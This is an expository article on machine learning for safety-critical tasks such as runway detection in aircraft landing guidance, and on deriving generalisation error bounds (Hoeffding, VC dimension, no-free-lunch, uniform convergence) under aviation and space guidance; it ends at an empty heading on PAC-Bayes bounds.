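# Machine learning where software cannot be hand-written: performance on unseen data and the error bounds it needs

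## Why some tasks are learned rather than programmed

In machine learning, a program's behaviour comes from examples rather than from instructions written by a programmer. In the most common form, supervised learning, developers collect inputs together with the correct answers, and a training algorithm adjusts the numbers inside a mathematical function (its parameters) until the outputs closely match those answers. The resulting function is called the model. Such models recognise speech, analyse medical scans and find objects in camera images. Manufacturers also want to use them in aircraft, trains and cars, where a wrong output can kill people and developers have long had to show that their software meets a written specification. Many learned models have no complete specification, so their developers instead report, as evidence, how often the model errs on inputs that were not used in training.

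### A runway detector

A visual landing guidance system can use a camera on an airliner's nose to work out, from each picture, where the aircraft is relative to the runway. EASA, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency, includes such a system among its use cases for aircraft. *LARD 2.0* (Bougacha, Delhomme and colleagues, 2026) presents a public collection of approach images for developing these systems and divides the work into three stages. The first draws a box around the runway. The second finds key points inside the box, typically the runway's four corners. The third computes the aircraft's position from those points and needs no machine learning.

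That last stage is geometry. A point X metres to one side of the camera's axis and Z metres ahead appears fX/Z pixels from the centre of the image, where f is the focal length in pixels. In Bougacha and colleagues' sample scenario, the image is 1,024 pixels wide with a 60-degree field of view, so f is 512/tan 30°, or about 887. A runway 45 metres wide spans about 143 pixels from 280 metres away and fewer than 7 from 6,000 metres. Given the runway's real width, the same formula converts its width in pixels into a distance. Recovering the full position and orientation from four corners takes more algebra, but of a similar kind. A programmer can write this code from a textbook, and a reviewer can check every line against the geometry.

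Finding the runway in the first place is harder to program. The input is about 3.1 million numbers (1,024 × 1,024 pixels, three colours each), the output is the four numbers that fix a box, and no textbook gives a formula for getting from one to the other. Programmers have written rules for the task, but the rules were not good enough. *LARD* (Ducoffe, Carrere and colleagues, 2023), the paper that introduced the first version of the image collection, reviews hand-written detectors that mark the pixels where brightness changes sharply and then search among them for shapes such as straight lines. This was a reasonable approach, because runways have long parallel edges and standard painted markings. According to the paper, however, such detectors rely heavily on expert knowledge of the particular setting, perform badly when there are other objects near the runway, and generalise poorly.

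Computer vision as a whole also moved from hand design to learning. Engineers used to design the image features that recognition programs relied on. In deep learning, many-layered neural networks learn those features as well. The error rate on ImageNet, a standard test of naming the object in a photograph, fell from 26% with traditional methods to under 3% with deep learning, according to the National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), a report by a US expert committee.

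### True error, measured error and the bound

Developers of a runway detector first write down the conditions in which it is meant to work, called its operational design domain. Bougacha and colleagues include a distance of 280 to 6,000 metres from the runway threshold, a path within 3 degrees of the centreline, good weather, and a runway with striped threshold markings. Their collection has around 110,000 images of 260 airports, taken from three virtual globes and two flight simulators. They put about half the airports in a training set and the rest in a test set.

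Developers use the training set to fit the model's parameters and a validation set to choose whatever training leaves open, such as the number of layers in the network. They use the test set for neither. The *Machine learning handbook* (2024) from ECSS, Europe's space-standards body, defines the test set as data for assessing the model, independent of the training data. If a developer looks at the test results, changes the detector and tests again on the same images, they are using the test set as a validation set.

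Counting errors requires a criterion for a correct answer, and the choice of criterion can substantially change a detector's score. Bougacha and colleagues score runway detectors by average precision, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls with both missed runways and false alarms. One of their detectors scores 0.97 when the overlap between its box and the true box (the shared area divided by the combined area) must be at least half. The same detector scores 0.81 when the overlap must be at least three quarters.

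Suppose the developers settle on one criterion for whether the detector, h, is wrong about an image. The measured error on n images is the fraction that h gets wrong. The true error, R(h), is the average error over all the images that the camera could deliver in use. Nobody can compute it, because most of the landings that would produce those images have not happened. The generalisation gap is the true error minus the measured error on the training data. If a detector fails on 0.2% of training images and 1.5% of test images, the developers' best estimate of the gap is 1.3 percentage points. This is an estimate because a different set of test airports would have given a different test error.

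An error bound puts a limit on that uncertainty. Condurache, in *A Safety View on Generalization for Machine Learning*, written from the car-parts maker Bosch, states the requirement as

P(R(h_S) > ε) < δ

where S is the randomly drawn set of examples and h_S is the model that training produces from it. In words: with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the data, the true error is no higher than ε. The two small numbers concern different things. The first, ε, is a rate of mistakes over images. The second, δ (delta), is the accepted probability that the data were unrepresentative enough to make the bound false. If a hundred teams each drew their own data and computed a bound with δ = 0.05, about five of the bounds at most should turn out false, and no team could tell from its own data whether it was among the unlucky ones.

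All this depends on the assumption that all examples, past and future, are drawn independently from one unchanging distribution. Runway images don't fit this assumption well. Ducoffe and colleagues made about 451 training images for each of 32 runways, and they warn that thousands per runway would be too alike and would risk overfitting (a close fit to the training examples and worse results elsewhere). Splitting the data by airport solves part of the problem, because no test runway then appears in training. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026), which also concerns runway detection, splits at random by runway for a similar purpose. Even with such a split, the number of independent examples for judging performance at new airports is closer to the number of airports than to the 110,000 images.

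Bougacha and colleagues started with the 300 busiest airports in the world and dropped those with poor satellite imagery, so their airports are not a random sample. They drew camera positions uniformly within the operational design domain, so an aircraft near the edge of the permitted cone counts as much as one near the middle. Ducoffe and colleagues had clustered their positions around the centre to look more like real landings. Any measured error is therefore an average over a distribution the researchers chose, and a bound computed from it holds for that distribution.

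### From examples to a number

Some tasks are learned because people can recognise a right answer without being able to write a rule that finds it. A passenger who could not begin to program a runway detector can point at the runway. For the LARD images, the developers set the camera's position and know the coordinates of the runway's corners, so they can calculate the correct box with the projection formula instead of marking it by hand. This is easier than finding a runway in a picture, so they use it to generate training data. Bougacha and colleagues still had to do some labelling by hand. They found their database of runway coordinates too inaccurate, so they labelled the threshold markings on 500 overhead images and trained a separate detector on them to correct the rest.

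The simplest program "learned" from examples is a table that stores every training image with its correct box and returns "no runway" for any other image. Its measured error on the training set is zero. But the number of possible images of this size has more than seven million digits, so in flight the camera will practically never produce a stored image again, and the table will almost always return "no runway". Since every image in the operational design domain contains a runway, the table's true error is close to 100%.

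A neural network, like a lookup table, may reach zero error on the training set. Its only advantage over the table is how it handles other images, so success on the training examples cannot be the reason to trust it. According to Condurache, expert systems, which engineers build largely from specialists' knowledge of cause and effect, need fewer examples than learned systems, but learned systems have displaced them mainly because they handle new samples better, provided the data were properly sampled. No method can do well on every conceivable task (the no-free-lunch theorem), so a network that generalises does so partly because assumptions in its design happen to suit images of the real world.

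How well a learned system generalises is then a factual question, and a finite sample leaves the answer uncertain. Future Transport-News' *Daedalean concludes joint FAA project on neural network based runway landing guidance* reports that Daedalean's system, tested in a project with the US aviation regulator, spotted a runway outside its training set from almost 5 km away. This shows that the system can recognise a new runway, but not whether it would miss one in ten or one in ten thousand.

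A general impression that the software works is enough for sorting holiday photographs. An aviation authority has to compare the detector with a safety target, or with the pilot it would assist, so it needs an error rate and some indication of how far to trust that rate. This last step, from generalisation to an error bound, is also the weakest, because the bound depends on its assumptions. The National Academies note that statistical guarantees on a model's loss exist "but they make assumptions that are violated in practice". A bound derived from independent sampling applies to the aircraft only to the extent that its flights resemble the sample.

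### Where the idea came from

The earliest case for machine learning was mainly that it would save programming work, not that some rules were impossible to write. In *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers*, Samuel (1959) complained that methods of solution had to be specified "in minute and exact detail", which took time and money. He expected that computers able to learn from experience would eventually remove much of this work. He could program the rules of checkers (draughts), which are short and complete, but he lacked a way to play well. He estimated that exploring every line of play would take about 10²¹ centuries, so his program looked a few moves ahead and scored the resulting positions with a weighted sum of features such as the advantage in pieces. The program was given the rules, a sense of direction and an incomplete list of features with unknown weights,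 and in 8 to 10 hours of machine time it learned to play better than Samuel.

Samuel also used a table successfully. His program saved board positions with the scores it had computed by looking ahead, say, three moves. When a later three-move search ended at a saved position, the stored score already covered three more moves, so the program was in effect looking six ahead. He called this rote learning, "perhaps the most elementary type of learning worth discussing". It helped because board positions recur and the rest of the program could handle positions missing from the table. A table can also be enough when it covers the full range of inputs, as in some aircraft collision-avoidance systems. Camera images do not recur the way board positions do, and a table cannot cover their full range.

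By the 1990s, the reason for using machine learning had shifted from saving labour to not knowing how to write the program. Tom Mitchell's textbook *Machine Learning* (1997) defines a program as learning if its performance on some class of tasks, by some measure, improves with experience. This definition requires a measure of success but no description of how to achieve it. One use Mitchell lists is in domains that people understand too poorly to write effective algorithms, such as face recognition. In *Understanding Machine Learning* (2014), Shai Shalev-Shwartz and Shai Ben-David give the complexity of a task and the need to adapt to change as reasons to prefer learning. They count as complex both tasks that people do routinely without being able to say how, such as driving and understanding images, and the analysis of data sets too large for any person. Their textbook also uses a version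 of the memorising table to introduce overfitting.

The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi wrote in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) that "we can know more than we can tell", and gave recognising a face as one example. The economist David Autor, in *Polanyi's Paradox and the Shape of Employment Growth* (2014), used this idea to explain why computers took over routine work with explicit rules long before they could manage tasks that require common sense or skilled visual judgement. He wrote that engineers can get round this problem by having a machine infer the unspoken rules from examples, or by rearranging the environment until simple rules are enough.

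Some transport tasks can be programmed if the surroundings are adapted to them. Airliners can already land automatically, as Ducoffe and colleagues note, but the equipment is expensive to install and maintain and its use reduces the number of landings per hour, so crews use the function only in bad weather. Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues (2021) give the example of driverless metros, which date from the 1980s, in *Machine Learning in Certified Systems*, a white paper by engineers from companies including Airbus, Renault and the French railway SNCF. These metros contain no machine learning and authorities certify them from end to end, but they need a controlled environment, new tracks and new trains. People can program automatic landing with equipment on the ground, but they have not managed to program landing by eye well at airports as they are. The runway detector can be seen as a way to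 avoid changing the airport.

### The missing specification

If nobody can state the rule for a task, nobody can fully state the requirement either. Delseny and colleagues treat this as a separate problem, which they call specifiability. Their example is a system that has to detect pedestrians. A dictionary defines a pedestrian as a person going on foot, which excludes people in wheelchairs. An engineer can write "person" instead, but the dictionary defines that as "human", which makes the requirement no clearer. Delseny and colleagues concede that any definition outside mathematics has this weakness. It matters most when the concept in the requirement is far removed from the data the machine receives, as it is in the tasks for which people want machine learning.

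One proposal is to treat the training data as part of the specification. Where developers cannot put a requirement into words, labelled examples show what they meant, and the data must meet the standards that engineers apply to written requirements, such as correctness, completeness and consistency. This is sensible, but it means that every labelling decision also defines what the system is meant to do.

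The runway images show how much one such decision can matter. At a large airport with several runways, an aircraft may be inside the permitted approach cone of one runway and slightly outside that of its neighbour, which raises the question of whether the detector should report the neighbour. Bougacha and colleagues labelled such neighbours "Extended ODD" and trained one detector to find only the runways inside the domain and another to find both kinds. The detectors' average precision, with boxes that overlap by half counted as correct, was as follows.

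| Runways that count as correct | Detector trained on runways inside the domain | Detector trained on both kinds |
|---|---|---|
| Inside the domain only | 0.97 | 0.87 |
| Both kinds | 0.91 | 0.97 |

Each detector scores better under the definition its developers used to train it. The second detector scores poorly in the first row largely because the scoring counted real runways it found as false alarms. The first detector found more than half of the neighbouring runways, although none had been a target in its training. Delseny and colleagues list it as an open challenge to identify what training has added to the intended function and to decide whether to accept it.

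Without a specification, developers also have to check the result differently. For conventional software in aircraft or cars, they trace each requirement to code and each test to a requirement. The National Academies find that the large body of knowledge about safeguarding and validating software in this way is "not generally compatible" with technologies that are not driven by specifications. Developers rely instead on evidence from samples, which is less useful for locating faults. A failed requirement leads an engineer to a fault, whereas an error rate of 1.5% shows how often the detector fails but not on which approaches. An average over all airports can also hide one airport where it fails every time.

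Engineers can still write and check requirements for the operational design domain, the output format, the computing time and the entire position calculation. They can also prove certain properties of a network mathematically. Bougacha and colleagues cite work by Kouvaros and others that gives robustness guarantees for networks that locate key points on a runway. Such a proof can show that small disturbances of an image leave the answer nearly unchanged. It cannot show that the original answer was correct, because that would require a definition of a runway in pixels, which nobody has. Machine learning also makes redundancy harder to achieve. Aircraft designers like to compare two systems built in different ways, but Delseny and colleagues observe that people generally use machine learning for functions that no other technique performs as well. An equally good second system of a different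 kind is therefore hard to find.

### Choosing between learned and written software

In its engineering guidance, ECSS cautions that having data is no reason to build a model, and that a problem machine learning can solve may have a better solution. As a rule of thumb, it advises that developers can generally avoid a data-driven approach where formal models, such as equations, already exist. Under this rule, the landing system's position calculation would stay hand-written and a network would search for the runway, which is how Bougacha and colleagues divide the work.

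For less obvious cases, ECSS provides a table of strengths, weaknesses, opportunities and threats to consult at the start of a project. It lists satisfactory behaviour on unseen inputs as a strength, with a footnote that the inputs must come from the same distribution as the training data. The weaknesses include dependence on the data, limited explanation of any single output, and "lack of confidence intervals", which are roughly what an error bound is meant to supply. The threats include overconfidence in the published literature. ECSS presents the table as a way to quantify the benefits of learning, but it has no weights or scores, so two teams could draw opposite conclusions from it.

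ECSS's questions about feasibility are more useful. Do the developers know how much data they would need? Is there a benchmark from competitors or the literature? Can they estimate the lowest error any method could reach, for instance from human performance? Would a solution without machine learning do as well for less effort, counting data collection and years of maintenance? Honest answers may well lead a team to write ordinary software instead. The ECSS guidance covers software in its criticality categories B to D but excludes category A, the most critical.

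Delseny and colleagues divide safety-critical railway work into tasks that machines perform, such as signalling and speed control, and tasks that people perform, such as driving and inspecting a train before departure. Deterministic systems without machine learning, certified by the European authorities, already perform the machine tasks. Most interest in machine learning concerns the human tasks, as one would expect from the tacit-knowledge account. Delseny and colleagues also see a use for it in the machine tasks, where a specification and a working program already exist, because processing data close to the sensors would avoid network delays.

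Drone racing is a clearer example of a task where learning was used although a hand-written solution was possible. The physics of flight is well known, and control theory provides methods for following a course. The National Academies report that a learned controller did better than those methods and beat the Swiss champion by half a second. When the organisers changed the track slightly, the human champions easily outperformed it. If a hand-written solution exists, learning can't be justified as the only option, and its gains have to be weighed against losses of this kind.

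### What the argument leaves open

If nobody can program a task by hand, that is a reason to use machine learning only if somebody has already decided to automate the task. Doing without the system is also an option. At present, a pilot has to see the runway at a specified distance when visibility is good, and this arrangement works. Ducoffe and colleagues motivate the runway detector partly by the prospect of airliners with a single pilot, who may not manage every task during landing. But a regulator could decide not to allow single-pilot airliners.

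People doing these tasks without machine learning also make errors, since pilots get tired and train drivers miss signals. The better arguments therefore compare the system's error rate with the human one. Delseny and colleagues write that autonomous trains will enter service only if they are at least as safe as today's trains, and that a camera system for checking the welds on car bodies must come with guarantees that it performs at least as well as the inspector it replaces. These comparisons require both error rates, and the human one, like the system's, is often missing.

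What people can program is also changing. ECSS describes a shift in software development from writing source code directly to using machine learning systems that generate code to achieve a desired behaviour. This weakens Samuel's original reason for machine learning, the labour of detailed programming. Some tasks that developers would have given to a neural network because a conventional program would have taken too much work to write may now get a conventional program, which reviewers can read and test against requirements.

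Code-writing systems change less where the specification is missing. Such a system still needs a description of what a runway looks like, and if that description is a set of labelled images, the resulting program is also a learned function. Suppose the system produces a thousand candidate detectors in ordinary code and the developers keep the one that does best on the LARD training images. They have selected a function by its fit to examples, so its measured error on those images is a training error. The detector may have overfitted, and the developers would need new images to measure by how much. They would gain code that a person can inspect, and a reviewer could perhaps find and fix its faults. Ducoffe and colleagues judged rule-based runway detectors unfavourably, but the programs they considered were written by people. Whether machine-written ones could match a neural network is an open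 empirical question.

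## Deriving an error bound from the training data

An advance bound is an error bound that developers compute from the training data and the learning method before they test the model. The standard derivation starts with a single model fixed before anyone collects data, then extends to a finite list of models, and finally to an infinite family, such as all networks of a given design. Each extension raises the number of examples the bound requires. For a network with a million parameters, which is small by current standards, that number is in the billions.

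### One model fixed before the data

Suppose a developer writes down a runway detector h first and collects n images afterwards. Score each image 1 if h gets it wrong and 0 if h gets it right. Under independent sampling, every score behaves like the toss of a biased coin that comes up 1 with probability R(h), the true error. The measured error, written R̂(h), is the average of the n scores. Hoeffding's inequality limits how far such an average is likely to stray:

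P(|R̂(h) − R(h)| ≥ ε) ≤ 2·exp(−2nε²)

*Statistical Learning Theory* (2008), a survey of the field, credits the inequality to Chernoff (1952) and, in its general form, to Hoeffding (1963). To prove it, let the excess be the sum of the n scores minus its expected value, and take any positive number s. If the excess is at least nε, then exp(s × excess) is at least exp(snε). A positive quantity reaches a given threshold with probability at most its mean divided by the threshold. Because the scores are independent, the mean of exp(s × excess) is a product of n separate means, each at most exp(s²/8) for scores between 0 and 1. The probability is therefore at most exp(ns²/8 − snε), which is smallest at s = 4ε, where it equals exp(−2nε²). The same argument gives the same bound for averages that are too low, and adding the two bounds gives the factor of 2. The proof requires independence because otherwise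 the mean may not split into a product.

With 1,000 images, the chance that the measured error is off by five percentage points or more is at most 2·exp(−5), or about 1.3%. Setting the right-hand side equal to δ and solving for n shows that a given δ requires n ≥ ln(2/δ)/(2ε²) images. For ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.05, that is 738 images. The formula does not depend on the number of parameters in the detector or the number of possible images.

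### Choosing the model after seeing the data

This result does not apply to a trained model, because the training algorithm picked the model for doing well on these same images. The memorising lookup table is the extreme case, but selection can mislead without any memorising. If 1,000 models each answer a yes/no question by tossing a coin, each has a true error of 50%. By Hoeffding's inequality, the chance that a particular model's error rate on 100 examples differs from 50% by 15 points or more is at most 2.2%. But the chance that at least one of the thousand gets 35 or fewer wrong is about 83%, and a developer who keeps the best performer will then choose one of these models.

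*Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021) describes the problem in terms of bad data sets, those on which a given model's measured error is misleading. Hoeffding's inequality guarantees that these are rare for each model but does not identify them. If different models have different bad data sets, together these may make up most of the data sets a developer could draw. Training then tends to select a model for which the training data are bad, because a misleadingly low error makes a model look best.

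The usual repair is to demand that the measured error be close to the true error for every model that training could have returned. Call the set of these models H and suppose it is finite, with |H| members. The probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities (the union bound), so

P(some h in H has |R̂(h) − R(h)| ≥ ε) ≤ 2|H|·exp(−2nε²)

Setting the right-hand side equal to δ gives the sample size that Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, states as a theorem:

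n ≥ ln(2|H|/δ) / (2ε²)

The guarantee covers every model in H at once, so it covers whichever one the algorithm picks, by whatever method. With ε and δ both at 0.05, a thousand models require 2,120 examples and a million models require 3,501. The increase is small because the number of examples required grows only with the logarithm of the number of models.

Developers have to fix H before they see the data. If they try one network design, dislike the training results and switch to another, H must include every model of both designs, and of any other design they might have switched to.

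A neural network stored in a computer belongs to a finite set of possible networks. A million parameters of 32 bits each can take 2^32,000,000 combinations of values, and the natural logarithm of that number is about 22.2 million. Dividing by 2ε² = 0.005 shows that the bound requires about 4.4 billion examples, 40,000 times the number of images in the LARD collection. Every bit in the description of the model adds about 139 examples to the requirement, and every 32-bit parameter adds about 4,400. Zhao reads the result as a form of Occam's razor, since a short description that fits many examples is unlikely to do so by accident.

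The number of examples required depends much more on ε than on δ. Cutting ε from 0.05 to 0.005 multiplies it by 100, while cutting δ from 0.05 to one in a billion adds only about 3,500 examples to the 4.4 billion.

If the trained model makes no mistakes on the training data, fewer examples are needed. A model with a true error above ε makes no mistakes on n independent examples with probability at most (1 − ε)^n, which is below exp(−εn). Applying the union bound gives n ≥ ln(|H|/δ)/ε, or about 444 million examples for the same network. This is a tenfold reduction, but still far too many runway photographs to collect.

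### Counting answers instead of models

Counting combinations of parameter values is crude, because many combinations produce the same answers. It also fails for parameters that can be any real number, since H is then infinite. In 1971, Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis found a better method, which counts the different patterns of answers that a family of models can produce on n examples. If each answer is yes or no, there are at most 2^n patterns, and two models with the same pattern have the same measured error. For many families, the number of patterns is far smaller than 2^n.

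True errors still depend on inputs outside the sample, so the proof introduces a second, imaginary sample of n examples, called a ghost sample. If a model's measured error is far from its true error, it is probably also far from its error on the ghost sample. The proof can therefore compare errors on the two samples, which depend only on the models' answers to those 2n examples. The derivation in *Statistical Learning Theory* then applies the union bound to the patterns of answers on these examples instead of to the models. The probability that any model in the family has measured and true errors more than ε apart is at most 2 × (number of patterns) × exp(−nε²/4). Using the ghost sample makes the exponent weaker than Hoeffding's.

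The remaining task is to count the patterns. A family of models shatters a set of points if, for every way of labelling the points yes or no, some model in the family gives those labels. The VC dimension, named after Vapnik and Chervonenkis, is the size of the largest set the family shatters.

Each model in the family of straight lines in the plane answers yes on one side of its line and no on the other. Three points that form a triangle have eight possible labellings. In two of them, all three labels are the same, and a line that misses the triangle produces either one. In the other six, one point's label differs from the other two, and a line can separate that point from the rest. The family therefore shatters these three points.

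No set of four points can be separated by a line under every yes/no labelling. If the points are the corners of a convex quadrilateral, no line can separate one pair of opposite corners from the other, because the segments joining the two pairs cross, and the crossing point would have to lie on both sides of the line. If one point lies inside the triangle formed by the others, no line can separate it from them, because any side of a line that contains the three outer points also contains the inner one. If three points lie in a row, no line can separate the middle one from its neighbours, for the same reason. The VC dimension of lines in the plane is therefore 3, and for hyperplanes in p dimensions it is p + 1.

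Once the number of examples n exceeds the VC dimension d, the number of patterns grows only like n^d (the Sauer–Shelah lemma). On 100 points, straight lines can produce at most 166,751 of the roughly 10^30 possible patterns. For the union bound, an infinite family therefore behaves like a modest finite list.

The VC dimension can differ greatly from the number of parameters. Zhao's example is models that classify x by the sign of sin(ax). They have only one parameter, a, but their VC dimension is infinite, because a sine wave of high enough frequency can match any labels on suitably chosen points. For networks of piecewise-linear units, a common kind, *Nearly-tight VC-dimension and pseudodimension bounds for piecewise linear neural networks* (2017) shows that the VC dimension grows roughly as the product of the number of weights, the number of layers and the logarithm of the number of weights.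 One million is therefore probably an underestimate of the VC dimension of a network with a million weights.

### The formula in the aviation guidance

EASA's *guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications* asks applicants to provide "quantifiable generalisation bounds" and prints a VC bound as an example. In the notation used here, with n training examples, it is

generalisation gap < √( (d·ln(2n/d) + ln(1/δ)) / n )

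Published versions of the bound differ in their constants. *When Is Accuracy Evidence?* (2026), which compares several bounds in simulations, uses a more conservative version for linear classifiers: √( (8/n)·(d·ln(2en/d) + ln(4/δ)) ), where e is about 2.718. The table gives both versions for a VC dimension of one million and δ = 0.05.

| Training examples | Gap, aviation formula | Gap, more conservative formula |
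|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 0.55 | 1.79 |
| 100 million | 0.23 | 0.71 |
| 1 billion | 0.09 | 0.26 |
| 10 billion | 0.03 | 0.09 |

With ten million examples and no training errors, the aviation formula bounds the true error at 55%, which is worse than tossing a coin on a yes/no question. The more conservative formula gives a bound above 1, which is vacuous because it holds for every model. Reducing the gap to 0.05 takes about 3.5 billion examples by the aviation formula and about 39 billion by the conservative one. Counting bit patterns gave 4.4 billion, so the more sophisticated theory hardly reduces the requirement, though it does cover parameters of unlimited precision.

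The aviation formula also needs n to be well above d, a condition that EASA does not state alongside it. With 500,000 examples and a VC dimension of one million, 2n/d equals 1, its logarithm is zero, and the formula gives a gap of 0.002. This result is absurd because a family with this VC dimension shatters some sets of 500,000 inputs, so a model's success on such a set may be no evidence of how it will perform on unseen data. An applicant with too little data could get a very small gap from the formula without realizing that it is invalid.

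EASA concedes that such bounds are often too large for neural networks unless the developers have an unreasonable amount of training data, and Delseny and colleagues say the same of most of the historical bounds. The bounds are large partly because they cover the worst model in the family under the worst distribution of inputs, whereas training rarely produces the worst model. Researchers have since derived tighter bounds that take the particular network into account.

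### What δ means

As in the example of the hundred teams, δ is a probability over possible data sets, and EASA defines it the same way. It is not the probability that this particular detector, trained on these images, is worse than its bound.

Suppose a thousand teams each build a detector whose true error is above the permitted 5%, and each uses a valid method to compute a bound with δ = 0.05. Up to about fifty of them may obtain a bound below 5%. If only those fifty apply for approval, every bound the regulator receives is false. The share of false bounds among applications depends on how many of the detectors built meet the 5% limit, which δ does not measure.

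Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, objects to such results on similar grounds and calls them formally "backwards". The results hold fixed the true task, which nobody knows, and average over data sets, even though the developers know which one they have. To turn them into a statement about that data set, someone has to assume how probable each possible task was before the data were seen. Wolpert acknowledges that this is the old dispute between Bayesian and other statisticians. A guarantee about the procedure is still useful to an authority that sees many applications, provided it also learns about the projects that failed.

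A small δ also does not protect against broken assumptions. It is the probability of an unlucky sample under independent sampling, so it does not account for an unrepresentative choice of airports. Since a δ of one in a billion requires so few extra examples, a very small value is weak evidence of a careful safety case.

### The no-free-lunch theorem

The VC bound holds for every distribution of inputs and labels, but it cannot provide knowledge about unseen cases without some assumption about the task. This follows from the no-free-lunch theorem, which Wolpert and Schaffer published in several versions in the 1990s.

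*The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021) uses bowls of oatmeal as an example. Each bowl is hot or cold, bright or dull, and smelly or not, which makes eight kinds, and the learner has to predict which kinds are tasty. If it has seen six of them, there are four ways to label the other two. Whatever the learner predicts, it is right about both under one labelling, about one under two labellings, and about neither under the fourth, so its average error on the unseen bowls is one half. The same holds for any other learner, including one that predicts the opposite of every pattern in the data. In general, averaged over all possible tasks with equal weight, every learner's error on unseen inputs equals that of random guessing.

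This does not contradict the VC bound, because the bound limits only the gap between measured and true error. Suppose someone labels runway images by tossing a coin. A small family of models will fit those labels badly, so its measured error will be near 50%, and the bound will correctly place the true error near 50% too. A family large enough to fit the labels perfectly has a VC dimension so high that the bound is vacuous. The measured error and the gap can both be small only if the family is small and suits the task. Developers have to choose the family before they see the data, so they have to base the choice on what they already know.

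The equal weighting of all tasks has drawn the most criticism. Nearly all conceivable labellings are random noise, so averaging over them uniformly assumes that past examples carry no information about new ones. Sterkenburg and Grünwald argue that anyone who concludes that all learning algorithms are equally good has to justify this assumption, and that Wolpert never did. In his later account, Wolpert treats the uniform distribution as a mathematical tool and denies that the theorems are an argument for it. He adds that showing the real distribution to be non-uniform does not show which of two algorithms is better, because a non-uniform distribution could favour either.

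A weaker version holds without any averaging. For every learner that works from data alone, there is a task on which it does badly while some other learner does well. According to a theorem in *Statistical Learning Theory*, for any learner and any fixed number of examples, there is a task that some rule solves perfectly but on which the learner's expected error is arbitrarily close to one half. This is enough to show that no algorithm guarantees low error on every task.

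Several researchers reply that real tasks are far from arbitrary. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning*, argue for a universal preference for compressible tasks, those whose labels a short program could generate. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023) argues similarly that the problems people care about share much structure and that neural networks are well matched to it. This is plausible for runways, which look much the same after a small shift of the camera. But it is a claim about the world, and Wolpert points out that arguments of this type assume a particular distribution over tasks instead of deriving one.

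Sterkenburg and Grünwald's answer seems the most useful. Many standard learning methods take two inputs, the data and a family of models chosen by people, and theory can justify the method relative to that family. If every model's measured error is within ε of its true error, the model with the lowest measured error has a true error at most 2ε above that of the best model in the family. With ε = 0.05, the trained detector's true error is at most ten percentage points above the lowest its design allows. How low that is depends on the design. Engineers who choose a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters across the whole picture, assume that a runway looks alike wherever it appears in the frame. They could not have derived this assumption from the training images alone, since a network without it may fit those images equally well.

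## Error bounds for large neural networks

The VC bound requires billions of examples for a network with a million parameters, yet developers train such networks on tens of thousands of images and find that they work well on new ones. Researchers have therefore looked for advance bounds that depend on the network that training produces. Some of these bounds are now well below 100%, but most of those apply to a compressed or randomised copy of the network, and the tightest ones require holding out part of the data, much like a test set.

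### Networks that fit random labels

In a well-known experiment, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, randomly relabeled all the training images in CIFAR-10, a collection with 50,000 small training photographs in ten classes. The labels then had no relation to the images, so no model could beat guessing on new images. With unchanged training settings, an image network with about 1.65 million parameters still got every training image right, but it got only 9.78% of the test images right, about what guessing would give. Trained on the real labels, the same design got every training image and 85.75% of the test images right.

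The result also held for ImageNet, which has 1.28 million training photographs in 1,000 classes. A larger network learned 95.20% of the random labels there and got 0.11% of the test images right. On CIFAR-10, networks could even fit images of pure noise. Zhang and colleagues proved that a two-layer network with 2n + d weights can reproduce any labels on n examples of d numbers each. For their version of CIFAR-10, that is about 102,000 weights, a sixteenth as many as the image network had.

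This means that a bound on the generalisation gap can't explain the smaller gap on the real labels if it depends only on the network's design and the number of examples, and holds for every distribution. Such a bound has to cover the random labels, where the gap was about 90 percentage points, so it can't be lower than that for the real labels, where the gap was about 14. The number of parameters doesn't separate good designs from bad ones either. A plain fully connected network with 1.74 million parameters also fitted the real CIFAR-10 labels perfectly, but it got only 52.39% of the test images right.

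One possible explanation is regularisation, the use of techniques that discourage complicated solutions, such as a penalty on large weights. When Zhang and colleagues switched these techniques off, test accuracy on ImageNet fell from 77.84% to 59.80%, still far above the 0.1% that guessing would give. Another possible explanation is that training can in practice reach only simple models. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) points out that, if this were so, the gap would have to be small, and the networks would have failed on the random training labels instead of memorising them.

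### Where uniform convergence fails

The union bound and the VC bound both require the measured error to be close to the true error for every model in a family at once, a property called uniform convergence. After the random-label experiments, many researchers kept this approach but shrank the family, for example to networks whose weights stay close to their starting values.

Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, measured how several of these bounds change with the training set size n. They trained five-layer networks on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. The test error fell in proportion to n^−0.43, while the bounds rose at least as fast as n^0.68. At these rates, ten times as much data would reduce the test error by a factor of 2.7 and increase the bounds by a factor of at least about 4.8. The bounds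 rose because they increase with the distance of the weights from their starting values, and the weights moved further when there were more examples to fit. The bounds behaved better when each training step used a larger batch of examples.

Nagarajan and Kolter then proved that uniform convergence can fail completely. In their example, each input has a few numbers that indicate its class and a very large number of random ones, the noise. Training adds up the inputs, so the learned weights contain the correct signal plus the sum of the noise in the training examples. The noise in a new input is almost unrelated to that sum, so the classifier nearly always gets the new input right. But if the sign of the noise is reversed in every training example, the classifier gets all of the altered examples wrong, even though the altered data set was exactly as likely to occur as the original.

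Every trained classifier therefore has its own bad data set. Uniform convergence lets the theorist ignore a fraction δ of all possible data sets, but they must be the same data sets for every classifier, so some bad ones remain. As a result, the best uniform convergence bound is at least 1 − ε, for a tiny ε, even though the true gap is at most ε. This holds even if the family contains only the classifiers that training produces.

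The proof covers training without explicit regularisation and bounds that limit the error in both directions, the kind existing techniques provide. It doesn't show that image networks in general behave like the example. But Nagarajan and Kolter found the same effect in a trained network with 100,000 hidden units, and they conjecture that large networks learn a boundary that is simple overall, with tiny irregularities near the training examples. *On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning* (2022) points out that uniform convergence may be necessary for a problem to be learnable at all, yet fail to explain why one algorithm succeeds on one distribution.

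### PAC-Bayes bounds

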